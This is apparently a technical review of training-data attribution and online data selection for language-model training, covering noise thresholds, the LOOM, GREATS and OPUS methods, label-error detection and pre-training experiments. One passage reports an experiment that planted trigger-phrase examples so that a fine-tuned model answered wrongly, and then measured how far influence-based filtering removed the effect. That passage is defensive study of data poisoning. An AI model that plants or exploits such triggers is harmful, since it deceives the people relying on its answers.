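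Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and an early example has gradient (2, 1). Its update changes the parameters by (-0.2, -0.1). If a later example has the same gradient, the dot product of the two gradients is 5. Multiplying by the learning rate gives 0.5, so the later update removes half of the difference that the early example made. A second later example with that gradient removes half of what is left. If the later example's gradient is perpendicular to the early one's, the dot product is zero and the later update removes none of the difference.

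Later training can reduce the effect of an earlier copy of an example without the model forgetting the example, because the later copies teach the same thing. Wang and colleagues saw this when they trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles for three epochs (full passes through the data). They used a training passage about a military video game as the test text and looked for the training examples that had influenced it most. After the second and third epochs, the top example was the passage itself. After the first epoch, it was a different passage, about the history of war, because later training had reduced the effect of the exact copy.

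Gradient size helps explain why the first examples in the Pythia-410M run kept more influence than those from the long middle period. Gradients are large at the start and shrink quickly, so later updates are too small to completely erase the effects of the first examples. The middle examples had smaller effects to begin with, and later data gradually erased those effects.

The evidence that Data Value Embedding correctly estimates an example's effect on the final model comes from a much smaller experiment. Wang and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST for three epochs with plain SGD. They then retrained it repeatedly, each time removing one image from either the last epoch or all three and keeping everything else unchanged. Their estimates had a high Spearman correlation with the measured effects, while estimates from classic influence functions had a very weak one. For the language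 models, they used SGD as a stand-in for Adam, compressed the gradients, and did not check the estimates by retraining.

In the one-step experiments, the scores had a correlation of 0.999 with the effect of an Adam step, which shows that the formula predicts that step well. This does not establish that the scores are accurate over a whole run, because the experiments did not test whether the effect lasts through later training, whether later examples would have taught the model the same thing, or how dropping examples at thousands of steps changes the final model.

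## How noise affects which examples are dropped

The numbers in this first example are invented. Suppose the true influence of training examples follows a bell curve with a mean and standard deviation of 1, so about 16% of the examples are harmful. Each estimate equals the true influence plus an independent random error, also with a standard deviation of 1. Dropping every example with a negative estimate would then be slightly worse than dropping none.

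The estimates have the same mean as the true influences but are more spread out. Independent variances add, so the estimates have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. Zero is 0.71 standard deviations below their mean, and 24% of a bell curve lies below that point. The table shows the effect on 1,000 examples whose influences add to 1,000.

| Rule | Dropped | Harmful ones among them | Helpful ones among them | Average true influence of those dropped | Total influence of those kept |
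|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | n/a | 1,000 |
| Drop estimates below 0 | 240 | 108 | 132 | +0.08 | 980 |
| Drop estimates below −1 | 79 | 52 | 27 | −0.32 | 1,025 |
| Drop truly harmful examples | 159 | 159 | 0 | −0.53 | 1,083 |

The sign rule catches about two-thirds of the harmful examples, but 55% of the examples it drops are helpful. Dropping only examples with estimates below −1 misses more of the harmful ones but gives a better result.

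### Shrinking the estimates

A very low estimate usually combines a low true influence with an error that lowers the estimate. Here, true influence and error have equal variances, so on average half of an estimate's distance from the mean is error. The best guess for an example's true influence is therefore halfway between its estimate and the mean of 1. That best guess is 0.5 for an estimate of 0, and 0 for an estimate of −1. Only examples with estimates below −1 are expected to do more harm than good, so −1 is the right cutoff.

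The general formula for the best guess is

m + k(x − m), where k = (variance of true influence) ÷ (variance of true influence + variance of error).

Here x is the estimate and m is the mean influence. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls each noisy estimate towards the mean. The best guess is negative when x is below −m times the ratio of the error variance to the true variance. In the example above, the threshold would be −0.25 if the error standard deviation were 0.5, and −4 if it were 2. At −4, the rule would drop only about 1% of the training examples.

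The best cutoff also depends on the average influence. If the average is zero, the best cutoff is zero however noisy the estimates are. If the average is negative, as it might be for general web text late in a specialized training run, the best cutoff is above zero. Dropping only the examples with negative estimates therefore removes too many when most of the data is good and too few when most of it is bad.

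Noise can also inflate the apparent amount of harmful data. Wang and colleagues found that about 16% of the Pile had negative In-Run Data Shapley values, and that this text included a significant amount of noisy data. If half the variance of those values were error, and the true values and errors both followed bell curves, only about 8% of the text would really be harmful. This figure is only a rough guide, because most actual scores are near zero and a few are very large. With such a distribution, the formula shrinks extreme scores too much and scores near zero too little.

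### Errors that averaging removes and errors that it does not

Researchers who score examples after training often average the scores from several runs of the scoring method, as Vary and colleagues describe, because each run has its own randomness and averaging reduces the resulting error. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) reports that this randomness often dominates the estimated influence of single examples on image models. On two of its datasets, the random starting parameters contributed more of this noise than the random batches did.

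*f-INE* (2025) uses a hypothesis test to check whether an example's influence can be distinguished from the variation between training runs. Across three training runs, its scores varied 64% less, relative to their average size, than those of LESS, a gradient-based method for choosing fine-tuning data.

An online selector has only one run, but it can use more target examples. If all the error came from sampling the target set, four times as many examples would cut the error variance to a quarter and move the threshold in the invented example from −1 to −0.25.

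Averaging over more samples does not help when the score measures the wrong quantity. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared different definitions of influence on a simple classifier of clothing images, where each could be calculated accurately. The sign of an example's influence after one update matched its sign after five updates 99% of the time. It matched the sign from the classic influence formula, which assumes that the model trains to a new minimum, only 52% of the time. Larger samples would not remove this disagreement, because the two definitions measure different quantities.

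### A batch as its own target set

One way to get more target examples is to use the candidate batch itself as the target. Gradient-matching methods such as GradMatch and CRAIG do this by choosing a weighted subset of the batch whose combined gradient is as close as possible to the batch's mean gradient. They need no separate target set, but no subset can match the mean gradient better than the full batch, which matches it exactly.

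*Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem: gradient matching favors noisy examples. Each example's gradient is included in the mean it is compared with, which raises its score, and the increase is largest for long, noisy gradients.

An invented batch contains four examples from data whose true mean gradient is (1, 0). The last example has a mismatched response and a long gradient that points in an unrelated direction.

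| Example's gradient | Product with the true mean | Product with the batch mean | Product with the mean of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| (1, −0.5) | 1 | 0.25 | −0.08 |
| (0, 4) | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Scoring each example against the batch mean gives the useless example by far the highest score, because the mean includes that example. Its product with itself is 16, and a quarter of that adds 4 to its score. Leaving each example out of the mean it is scored against lowers the useless example's score to its true value of 0.

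This works because the other examples are independent draws from the same data, so their mean gradient equals the true mean gradient on average. This removes the bias, but the scores are still noisy. The third example is helpful but scores slightly below zero because the bad example makes up a third of its target. In a batch of 128, each of the other examples makes up less than 1% of the target.

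The credit an example gets for resembling itself also shrinks as batches grow, but it can still matter. If the noise in an example's gradient has 128 times the squared length of the shared signal, this credit doubles the example's apparent alignment in a batch of 128. Near-copies in the same batch bring back part of the bias, because each copy contributes to the other's target.

Chen and colleagues built their method, LOOM (leave-one-out matching), on this correction. At each step it:

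1. Computes the gradients of 128 candidates and rescales them with Adam's preconditioner from the previous step.
2. Averages the products of each candidate's gradient with those of the other 127.
3. Adds candidates one at a time, choosing the one that most reduces the estimated error of the update. A candidate is eligible only if it has positive alignment left after allowing for its overlap with the examples already chosen.
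4. Recalculates the weights of the chosen examples after each addition, without letting any weight fall below zero.
5. Stops at 64 examples, or earlier if no eligible candidate remains, and updates the model on the weighted average.

LOOM keeps at most a fixed share of the batch, and a sign test can stop selection before it reaches that limit. Its score estimates whether an example helps on the training data as a whole, not on a separate target set.

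In theory, the best weight for an example is proportional to the strength of the shared signal in its gradient divided by the variance of its noise. The whole update should also be shrunk when the signal is weak, as each score is. If the chosen examples have a combined gradient signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the ideal update contains half of the true gradient, and with a ratio of 9 it contains nine-tenths. LOOM doesn't shrink the update because Adam mostly cancels changes in the overall size of the gradient. Adding this step changed average accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points.

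### When half a batch beats the whole

Chen and colleagues also work out when an update on part of a batch is more accurate than an update on all of it. They model each gradient as the same signal plus random noise, with more noise in some gradients than others. They define an update's error as the expected squared distance between its gradient and the true mean gradient.

The table applies this to batches of four, for a signal with a squared length of 1.

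| Noise variances | Heterogeneity | Error with all four, equal weights | Error with the best two | Error with all four, best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1, 3, 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 1, 1, 9, 9 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

When both halves of a batch are equally noisy, using the whole batch is better than using only half. With examples weighted equally, the whole batch and the cleaner half do equally well when the noisier half has three times the noise variance of the cleaner half, and above that ratio the cleaner half alone does better.

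The heterogeneity index is used to judge whether training on part of a batch works better than training on all of it. It is the average signal-to-noise ratio of the best half of the batch, divided by the harmonic mean of the ratios for the whole batch. The harmonic mean is one divided by the average of the reciprocals, so a few very noisy examples pull it down sharply. Keeping only the best half works better when the index is above 2. For other selection ratios, the index is calculated for the share kept and must exceed one divided by the selection ratio.

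The last column shows a limit of this result. Noisy examples still carry some information, so the best weighting of all four examples always does at least as well as the best weighting of two. The theorem compares a good weighting of half the examples with an equal weighting of all of them, so it supports reweighting more strongly than discarding. The model also contains no harmful examples, since every gradient points in the right direction on average.

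Chen and colleagues measured heterogeneity between 2 and 6 on real fine-tuning batches. It rose during training as the shared signal became weaker relative to the noise. On ScienceQA, a set of short and fairly uniform science questions, it stayed near the break-even value of 2. These measurements may be too high, because random errors in the estimated signal-to-noise ratios make the examples look more different from each other than they are.

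Measuring the update directly avoids this problem. The researchers paused a Llama-3.1-8B model at step 400 and calculated a reference gradient from 4,096 held-out training examples. They then applied each method to 200 new batches. LOOM's update had 0.61 times the error of the full-batch update. This is good evidence that half a batch can give a more accurate update than the full batch, at least for that model at that point in training.

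### Which parts of LOOM matter

The researchers also changed one part of LOOM at a time and measured both the error of the update and the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on four fine-tuning tasks.

| Version | Average accuracy (%) | Error relative to the full batch |
|---|---|---|
| LOOM | 56.53 | 0.61 |
| Each example included in its own target | 53.74 | 1.38 |
| No Adam preconditioner in the scores | 55.71 | 0.74 |
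| Equal weights for the chosen examples | 55.81 | 0.72 |
| Highest signal-to-noise ratios, ignoring overlap | 55.92 | 0.69 |
| No ridge term | 55.96 | 0.70 |
| Negative weights allowed | 55.02 | 0.58 |
| No limit of 64 examples | 56.61 | 0.55 |

Full-batch training averaged 54.20% accuracy. Putting each example back into its own target lowered accuracy more than any other change, to below that baseline. Removing the ridge term, a small penalty that stops the weights from fitting noise, lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point.

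Allowing negative weights gave one of the most accurate updates, as measured by first-order error, but lost 1.51 points, so a more accurate update by this measure does not always produce a more accurate model. A negative weight reverses the update for an example and trains the model to do worse on it. Chen and colleagues suggest that this harms the model in ways that first-order error does not capture. An example with a negative score may be worth dropping, but this result is evidence against training the model to unlearn it.

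The version with no limit on the number of examples comes closest to a sign rule, because alignment and overlap alone decide which examples get zero weight. It used 82% of each batch early in training and 60% late. Its accuracy differed by 0.08 points from that of the version that kept at most half, which is within the variation between random seeds.

### Tests with swapped responses

Nobody knows the true sign of an ordinary training example's influence, so researchers plant errors so that they have a list of bad examples to look for. Jiao and colleagues found that training Llama 3.1 8B on planted false facts made it give false answers much more often.

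Chen and colleagues replaced the responses in a random 20% or 40% of training examples with responses to other prompts from the same task. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on this data with each method and tested it on clean data. They set the selection methods to keep 64 of 128 candidates.

| Method | Corrupted share of the examples kept, at 20% corruption | Accuracy, no corruption | Accuracy, 20% | Accuracy, 40% |
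|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full batch | 20.0% | 54.20 | 51.10 | 47.35 |
| Random half | 20.0% | 52.55 | 49.60 | 45.70 |
| Highest loss | 43.6% | 52.78 | 47.20 | 41.90 |
| CRAIG | 29.8% | 53.40 | 49.80 | 45.60 |
| GradMatch | 27.5% | 53.68 | 50.20 | 46.30 |
| GREATS | 9.8% | 54.58 | 52.70 | 50.10 |
| LOOM | 3.6% | 56.53 | 55.40 | 53.30 |

Choosing the examples with the highest loss did worst, because a mismatched response has a high loss. Gradient matching also selected more corrupted examples than random selection would, as expected from the self-resemblance argument. At 40% corruption, scores fell from their clean-data levels by 3.2 points for LOOM, 4.5 for GREATS, 6.9 for full-batch training and 7.4 for GradMatch.

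The 43.6% figure for highest-loss selection cannot be right as described. With 20% corruption, a batch of 128 contains about 26 corrupted examples on average. Even if a method kept all of them, they would make up only 40% of the 64 examples kept. Either the selection ratio or the counting method must have been different for this result.

LOOM also dropped many clean examples. If it filled its quota of 64, it dropped about 24 of the 26 corrupted examples and about 40 clean ones. A method that always drops half the examples must drop mostly clean ones when only a fifth are corrupted.

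The comparison with GREATS partly reflects the small size of the GREATS target set. GREATS used clean target examples, but only five per task, while each LOOM target was an average of 127 gradients. If single gradients are equally noisy in both cases, the GREATS target has about 25 times the variance of a LOOM target. Chen and colleagues did not report results for GREATS on corrupted data with a larger clean target set.

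Random swaps also suit LOOM particularly well, because mismatched responses push the model in different directions and their gradients largely cancel in the average. If a fifth of the examples all taught the same mistake, their gradients would add up and the mistake would become part of the target. A clean target set could still expose it.

### Tests with wrong labels

The most common test of this kind uses classifiers. In the version described in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025), researchers mislabel 10% of the training data, train a model, and rank the examples by self-influence. Mislabelled examples tend to have high self-influence because they are unusual for their class. The test evaluates this ranking, not a rule that drops examples whose estimated influence is negative.

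Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, looked for unusual gradients instead of negative influence scores. They reasoned that most examples help a trained model, so the harmful minority should stand out. On a simple linear problem, influence scores worked well, and the mislabelled points had large negative values. But on a curved problem with a small neural network, the scores of mislabelled and normal points overlapped.

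The curved problem had 250 points, 20 of them with wrong labels. Most of the influence methods correctly classified 82% of the points as good or bad, which is worse than the 92% a program would have scored by flagging nothing. Outlier detection classified 96% to 98% correctly.

Better detection did not always produce a better model. The researchers removed the flagged points, retrained the network and tested it on 100 points. The outlier method with 96% detection accuracy raised test accuracy from 90% to 96%, while the two with 98% lowered it to 87%. Some of this difference may be due to chance because there were so few test points.

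The advantage of outlier detection was smaller on realistic data. Chhabra and colleagues used photographs labeled by human annotators; in the noisiest ten-class version, about 40% of the labels were wrong. Removing 5% of the training data and retraining raised accuracy from 82.3% to 84.2% with the best outlier method and to 83.4% with gradient products like those used by TracIn. They also fine-tuned a language model on four text tasks with 20% of the labels flipped, keeping the best 70% of the examples. Outlier detection did best on three tasks and tied on the fourth.

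Evidence from images also supports a stricter threshold than zero. In their work on definitions of influence, Li and colleagues gave wrong labels to 20% of a set of photographs and ranked the training images by estimated harm to 5,000 clean ones. With one-step gradient products, 84% of the worst-scoring 1% had wrong labels. That share fell to 63% for the worst 5% and 51% for the worst 10%. The most extreme scores were fairly reliable, but dropping images further up the list would soon have removed mostly good ones.

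The results also depended on whether a method estimated an example's effect on the loss or on the model's raw score for the correct class. Removing the worst 10% of examples according to TracIn and retraining raised test accuracy by 1.06 points when TracIn used the loss and by 3.20 points when it used the raw score. Another method was worse overall at finding wrong labels when it used the raw score instead of the loss, so neither choice is always better.

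### Why real errors are harder to find

A swapped response is usually off-topic from its first sentence, but many real errors are much smaller. Li and colleagues tested both kinds of error by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions. They changed only the final answer in 500 examples and replaced only the explanation in another 500. In one example, the explanation correctly says a car key is about 2 inches long, but the answer given is the option for 2 feet.

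Scores based on the usual loss, averaged over the whole response, detected the wrong explanations better than the wrong answers. An answer may be a single token, so it has little effect on the average. Scores based on the answer token alone detected the wrong answers much more reliably. Scoring a target set by average loss could therefore miss an error that makes the whole example misleading.

In another test, the researchers planted examples that taught the model to answer wrongly only when a trigger phrase appeared in a particular context. The fine-tuned model gave the planted wrong answer to 80.9% of such prompts. When the researchers removed the 10% of examples that TracIn, using the answer token, scored worst and then retrained the model, this fell to 5.3%. But this depended on having target questions with the trigger, the right context and the planted answer. Other targets gave much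 worse results, often close to random. A developer who did not already know about the problem would be unlikely to include questions with all three.

Wrong labels also become harder to find once a model has memorized them. An example's gradient is proportional to the difference between one and the probability that the model gives to its label. If that probability rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the difference falls from 0.5 to 0.01. As the gradient shrinks, a negative influence score moves towards zero, and a small error can then change its sign.

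Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, avoid this problem by comparing the pattern of each gradient and ignoring its size. They flag an image if its gradient pattern fits better after they change its label to the closest other class. They tested the method on photographs with the noisiest human labels. When a model had memorized nearly all the wrong labels, the method ranked a wrong label as more suspicious than a correct one 94% to 96% of the time, compared with 73% to 76% for methods based on loss, gradient length or self-influence.

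Even this method missed many plausible mistakes. In a test with 1,000 classes, it found 97% of the labels that the researchers had changed to a random species but only 49% of those changed to a related one. In a 100-class dataset with real human errors, it found 54% of the wrong labels that came from a different broad category but only 28% of those that came from the correct category.

Studies of text have found similar differences. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) reports that random label errors in a set of tweets had distinctively high losses, while the losses of human errors overlapped more with those of correct labels. *NoiseBench* (2024) reports that models trained to find names in text memorized real errors immediately but took longer to memorize simulated ones. Online selection has an advantage if it can score examples before the model memorizes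 them, but it may have very little time to do so for real errors.

Real errors may also do less damage than artificial ones. *NoisywikiHow* (2023) found that, at the same error rate, an ordinary model generalized much better when the errors were real. It also found that few methods for training on noisy labels could resist both kinds of error, and that many worked only on the artificial kind. Tests with artificial errors can therefore exaggerate both the success of a filter and the benefit of using one.

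Searching for natural errors directly gives more modest results. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) used data valuation to choose 1% to 5% of the records in two collections used to train chatbots, then had a language model check them for annotation mistakes. Confirmed errors were 4.5 times as common among the selected records as in the whole collection in one case, and 2.2 times as common in the other. If 5% of all records in the first collection were wrong, about 22% of the selected ones would be wrong. This would help in deciding what to check, but dropping all the selected records would mostly remove good data.

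A text can also be harmful without containing any error, because training on it may move the model away from the target. Tests with planted errors cannot measure how well a method finds such examples. A low weight also does not always mean that something is wrong with an example. Chen and colleagues read the 500 examples to which LOOM gave the lowest weights in one run. In 31% the answer did not fit the question or its options, 19% were cut off or malformed, 17% were in an unusual format and 14% were near-copies of other examples in the batch. The remaining 19% were correct and well written. The researchers did not compare these 500 examples with a random sample, so it is unclear how much more common the faults were among them than in the rest of the data.

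## Pre-training experiments

Finding out whether selection improves pre-training requires training models with and without it, and such comparisons are easy to get wrong. In *No Train No Gain* (2023), Kaddour, Key and colleagues tested several methods meant to speed up the pre-training of BERT and T5, two older language models. Some of these methods chose which examples to learn from in each batch. The gains vanished when every method had the same computing budget and the baseline's learning rate fell fully by the end of its run.

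A model's loss usually drops noticeably as the learning rate falls. Ordinary training stopped halfway through a longer run's schedule therefore looks worse than it would with a schedule of the right length.

The main experiments on influence-based selection differ in almost every other respect too.

| Method | Model and training data | Target set | Rule | Main baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-Run Data Shapley | GPT-2 Small, 10 billion tokens of the Pile | The Pile's validation set | Delete texts with negative totals, then train again | The original run |
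| GREATS | GPT-2 Small, OpenWebText | 16 OpenWebText examples | Keep 8 of 16 candidates at each step | Update on all 16 |
| OPUS | GPT-2 Large and XL, FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu | Web documents that resemble the test benchmarks | Draw 16 of 32 candidates at each step, favoring high scores | Random text, same number of update tokens |
| OPUS | Qwen3-8B, SciencePedia | Held-out text | Keep half of the candidates at each step | Random text, and the whole collection |

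Only the first uses the sign of the score, and it does so after a run has finished.

### Deleting texts with negative totals

Wang and colleagues scored about 10 billion tokens from the Pile during a GPT-2 training run, deleted the texts whose total In-Run Data Shapley scores were negative (about 16% by the second-order scores), and trained a new model on the rest. Whether they used first-order or second-order scores, the new model reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer iterations than the original.

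This is the closest pre-training test of discarding examples with negative estimated influence, but neither run discarded them during training. Doing so would make batches smaller and noisier, and would require processing the harmful texts to score them.

The 25% reduction counts only the iterations of the second run. In an earlier version of the paper, Wang and colleagues put a full GPT-2 training run at about four days on one A100. If the original run takes one unit of computing time to reach the chosen loss, a first-order scoring run of that length takes about 1.08 units and the run on the cleaned data takes 0.75, for a total of 1.83. If the scoring run served no other purpose, it would take five later runs on the cleaned data to save more computing time than the scoring run used. With second-order scores, which more than double the training time, it would take nine. However, the scoring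 run also produces a usable model, so a developer who planned several runs anyway would lose much less computing time.

An online rule that also needed 25% fewer updates would save about 8% of the computing time. The saving is smaller than 25% because dropping 16% of candidates after scoring them adds about 13% to the work for each example kept, and the scoring itself adds nearly another 10%. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that scores from a half-trained model are as useful as totals from a finished run, and that smaller batches do no harm.

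The result also concerns only one point on the loss curve, a loss of 3.75, where the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of about one in 43. The two runs reached that loss at different times, possibly with different learning rates, so the 25% lead there may be larger or smaller by the end of training.

Some of the texts the filter removed were visibly poor, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that others may have scored badly because they came from a different domain than the validation texts. Deleting texts by classic influence functions also sped up training, though slightly less. A comparison with a simple quality filter would be more informative, because if removing 16% of the texts with such a filter gave the same speedup, there would be little reason to compute influence.

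The models were also small. Wang and colleagues ran the comparison on GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, which both have fewer than half a billion parameters.

Ding and colleagues also tested deletion with their Adam-aware scores and report consistently higher validation accuracy than with SGD scores. They used SST-2, a film-review classification task, so the result is better evidence about fine-tuning a classifier than about pre-training a language model. It does support matching the score to the optimizer when choosing which examples to delete.

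### A small gain on OpenWebText

The pre-training test of GREATS directly compared selection with full-batch training. GPT-2 Small was trained on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and the target set came from the same collection.

GREATS reached a slightly lower test perplexity than the baseline. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. The developers of GREATS called the improvement marginal compared with their fine-tuning results. They suggested that selection helped only a little because the target and the training data came from the same source.

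This comparison is fairly demanding because both methods drew the same text and GREATS processed examples only about 7% more slowly than regular training. A gain at an equal number of steps is therefore close to a gain at equal computing time, even though GREATS updated the model on half as much data. However, the result doesn't test the rule of discarding examples with negative estimated influence, because GREATS keeps a fixed share of examples.

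### Predicting influence with a smaller model

*MATES* (Yu, Das and Xiong, 2024) tracks how the influence of texts changes during training without computing a gradient product for every candidate. It measures the influence of a sample of texts by updating the model on each one and checking the loss on a reference task. It then trains a small model to predict these values for the remaining texts, and repeats the process at intervals as the main model changes. This avoids scoring gradients at every step, but between updates the predictions are based on an older version of the model.

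MATES keeps a fixed share of the data. It outperformed random selection in tests on models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters trained on C4, and halved the total computation needed to reach certain levels of performance.

Group-MATES, the later method from Yu and colleagues, predicts the influence of a set of texts together. It improved the average score on 22 tasks by a relative 10% over DCLM-Baseline, a web collection that had already gone through a strong quality filter, and by a relative 5% over methods that score texts one at a time. These gains suggest that interactions between texts affect the final model. Neither method tests a cutoff at zero.

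In *OPUS*, Wang and colleagues describe both methods as earlier ways to select data during pre-training, but they do not use either as a baseline.

### What OPUS gained over random text

The OPUS experiments are much larger than those on GPT-2 Small. Wang and colleagues trained both GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) from scratch on 30 billion update tokens, taking candidates from a pool of 3 trillion tokens of FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. They evaluated the models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, common sense and language.

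The pre-training experiments also used FineWeb-Edu, a dataset in which a classifier scored each document for educational quality. One pool held 120 billion tokens from documents that scored 3, and the other held 80 billion tokens from documents that scored 4 or 5.

The next table compares OPUS with random text from the same pool. The last column leaves out the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), a pronoun test which accounts for most of the gap between sampling and greedy selection.

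| Model, optimizer and data | Random | OPUS | Gain | Gain without WSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, Muon, FineWeb | 39.72 | 40.25 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Large, AdamW, FineWeb | 39.29 | 41.43 | 2.14 | 2.16 |
| XL, Muon, FineWeb | 40.29 | 41.75 | 1.46 | 0.34 |
| Large, Muon, FineWeb-Edu score 3 | 41.17 | 41.72 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Large, Muon, FineWeb-Edu scores 4–5 | 41.28 | 42.04 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| XL, Muon, FineWeb-Edu score 3 | 41.81 | 44.99 | 3.18 | 1.51 |
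| XL, Muon, FineWeb-Edu scores 4–5 | 41.92 | 42.42 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

OPUS was ahead in every row, with or without WSC. This is decent evidence of a real benefit, even though the average gain on the other nine benchmarks was less than one point.

Most of OPUS's 1.46-point gain over random selection for GPT-2 XL on FineWeb comes from one benchmark, WSC. The WSC scores fit a test with 104 questions, of which the model trained with random selection got 38 right and the OPUS model got 50. That difference adds 1.15 points to the ten-benchmark average. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would get about 52 right. Many of the models in the tables got exactly 38, which suggests that they gave the same kind of answer almost every time. OPUS may only have made its model's answers less one-sided. With so few questions, the standard error of a single WSC score is also nearly five points.

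GPT-2 Large with AdamW gives much better evidence. OPUS raised scores there on nine of the ten benchmarks and lowered the tenth by only 0.1 points. The gains included 5.3 points on easy science questions, 3.9 on CommonsenseQA, and 2.9 each on general knowledge and HellaSwag. HellaSwag, one of the more stable tests, rose by more than two points in three of the seven rows and changed by less than 0.6 in the other four.

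Wang and colleagues report a headline gain of 2.2 points for GPT-2 XL on FineWeb, but this doesn't match their results table. There, the gains in the four FineWeb settings range from 0.53 to 2.14 points, and the largest is for GPT-2 Large. The main results also give only one score per setting, with no error bars or repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation between settings is due to chance.

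### Random selection sometimes beat GREATS

Wang and colleagues also ran GREATS as a baseline. On FineWeb, it scored below random selection in three of the four settings. For example, it averaged 39.41 for GPT-2 Large with Muon, compared with 39.72 for random selection. The exception was GPT-2 Large with AdamW, where GREATS scored 39.67 and random selection 39.29. On the higher-scoring FineWeb-Edu pool, GREATS scored slightly above random selection for both models.

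These results are less favorable to GREATS than those on OpenWebText, even though the random baseline here used the same number of update tokens as GREATS, not twice as many. One possible reason is that GREATS scores examples as if the optimizer were plain SGD, which is a poor approximation of Muon. But GREATS also fell below random selection for GPT-2 XL with AdamW, so the choice of optimizer doesn't fully explain the pattern. The experimenters were also testing a competing method and may have spent less effort on tuning GREATS.

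The offline filters selected data before training, and far more strictly than OPUS did. They scored the whole 3-trillion-token FineWeb pool and kept 30 billion tokens, or 1%, while OPUS drew 60 billion tokens and kept half. Some filters still did nearly as well as OPUS. For GPT-2 Large with Muon, a filter called QuRating averaged 40.20, against 40.25 for OPUS. For GPT-2 XL with Muon, the FineWeb-Edu classifier averaged 40.74, and with WSC left out, its average and that of OPUS differed by 0.05 points.

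Small differences like these don't establish that choosing data at every step is better than filtering it once. A comparison with an offline filter that uses the same target and selection ratio would isolate the effect of timing more clearly.

### Training on everything OPUS looked at

Wang and colleagues describe their main comparison as compute-matched because every method updates on 30 billion tokens, but this count excludes the computation used for scoring. In their talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they gave running times of 2,083 minutes for OPUS and 1,985 for random selection. OPUS therefore took 4.9% longer than random selection. They reported 4.7%, which is the extra time as a share of the OPUS run. Neither percentage includes the one-time work of building the target pool. The count of update tokens also excludes the work of preparing the offline filters.

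An extra 5% of random text would probably not close the larger gaps. Training on all 60 billion tokens that OPUS drew would be a more interesting test. Wang and colleagues trained models on that much random text, which is close to a full-batch baseline except that it makes more updates instead of using larger batches.

| Model, optimizer and data | OPUS, 30 billion | Random, 60 billion | OPUS without WSC | Random without WSC |
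|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, AdamW, FineWeb | 41.43 | 39.60 | 41.76 | 39.94 |
| XL, Muon, FineWeb | 41.75 | 41.29 | 41.05 | 41.61 |
| Large, Muon, FineWeb-Edu scores 4–5 | 42.04 | 42.15 | 42.44 | 42.78 |
| XL, Muon, FineWeb-Edu scores 4–5 | 42.42 | 42.59 | 42.75 | 43.05 |

On the nine benchmarks other than WSC, training on everything was better in three of the four settings, by 0.3 to 0.6 points. OPUS came close in about half the computing time, which is encouraging for developers with plenty of text and a fixed computing budget. The results mostly favor using all the text if a developer is running out of it.

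Wang and colleagues justify OPUS by arguing that developers must get more from each token, because they expect high-quality public text to run out between 2026 and 2028. OPUS gets more from each token it trains on, but it discards as many as it uses, which fits poorly with that aim. A developer could save the rejected texts and offer them for selection again later, which would make better use of a limited supply. Testing that would require a longer run over the same collection.

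The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that OPUS with 30 billion tokens beats training on 200 billion, but the random runs in the main tables stop at 60 billion. On FineWeb-Edu, the 60-billion-token random run for GPT-2 Large scored 42.15, higher than OPUS on either pool (41.72 and 42.04). For the claim to hold there, the model's score would have to fall over another 140 billion tokens.

### A handicap that may not be one

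The highest OPUS score, 44.99, came from GPT-2 XL trained on the FineWeb-Edu documents with a score of 3. The other methods in that comparison used documents with scores of 4 and 5. Wang and colleagues present this as a handicap for OPUS because it had to choose from worse text.

The random baselines suggest that the two pools were about equally good for these benchmarks. Training on random text gave an average score of 41.81 with the lower-scoring pool and 41.92 with the higher-scoring one. The lower-scoring pool was better for common-sense questions and worse for science and general knowledge. A document with a low educational score may be just as useful for predicting how an everyday scene will continue.

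OPUS itself averaged 42.42 with the supposedly better pool, down from 44.99 with the lower-scoring one, and WSC accounts for about 60% of that drop. The best estimate of OPUS's benefit on the lower-scoring pool is its gain over random text from the same pool, which was 3.18 points with WSC and 1.51 without it.

The same mismatch affects a result about training speed. On held-out FineWeb-Edu text, GPT-2 XL with OPUS needed 17 billion update tokens to reach the loss that random selection reached with 60 billion. But OPUS trained on documents with a score of 3, and the random baseline on documents with scores of 4 and 5. Documents with a score of 3 make up 60% of the two pools combined, so if the held-out text has a similar mix, OPUS had the advantage of training on text more like the test text. A random run on the score-3 documents would show how much of the speedup came from selection.

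### Aiming at the benchmarks

The choice of target set is a larger problem for interpreting the results. Wang and colleagues built it from the pre-training documents closest to the benchmarks' validation questions, so the target examples look like ordinary pre-training text but resemble the ten benchmarks used for the main results.

Retrieving documents similar to the benchmark questions is a sensible compromise between using the questions themselves and using random web pages. Benchmark questions have an unusual format, so their gradients may be a poor guide for a model that is learning from web pages. A lower loss on random web pages, however, may not help with the questions a developer cares about.

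But random selection used no information about the benchmarks, so part of the OPUS gain may come from that information rather than from scoring gradients at every step. A simple control would rank all candidates by the same text similarity and train on the top half. If OPUS still did better, the extra gain would be easier to attribute to influence.

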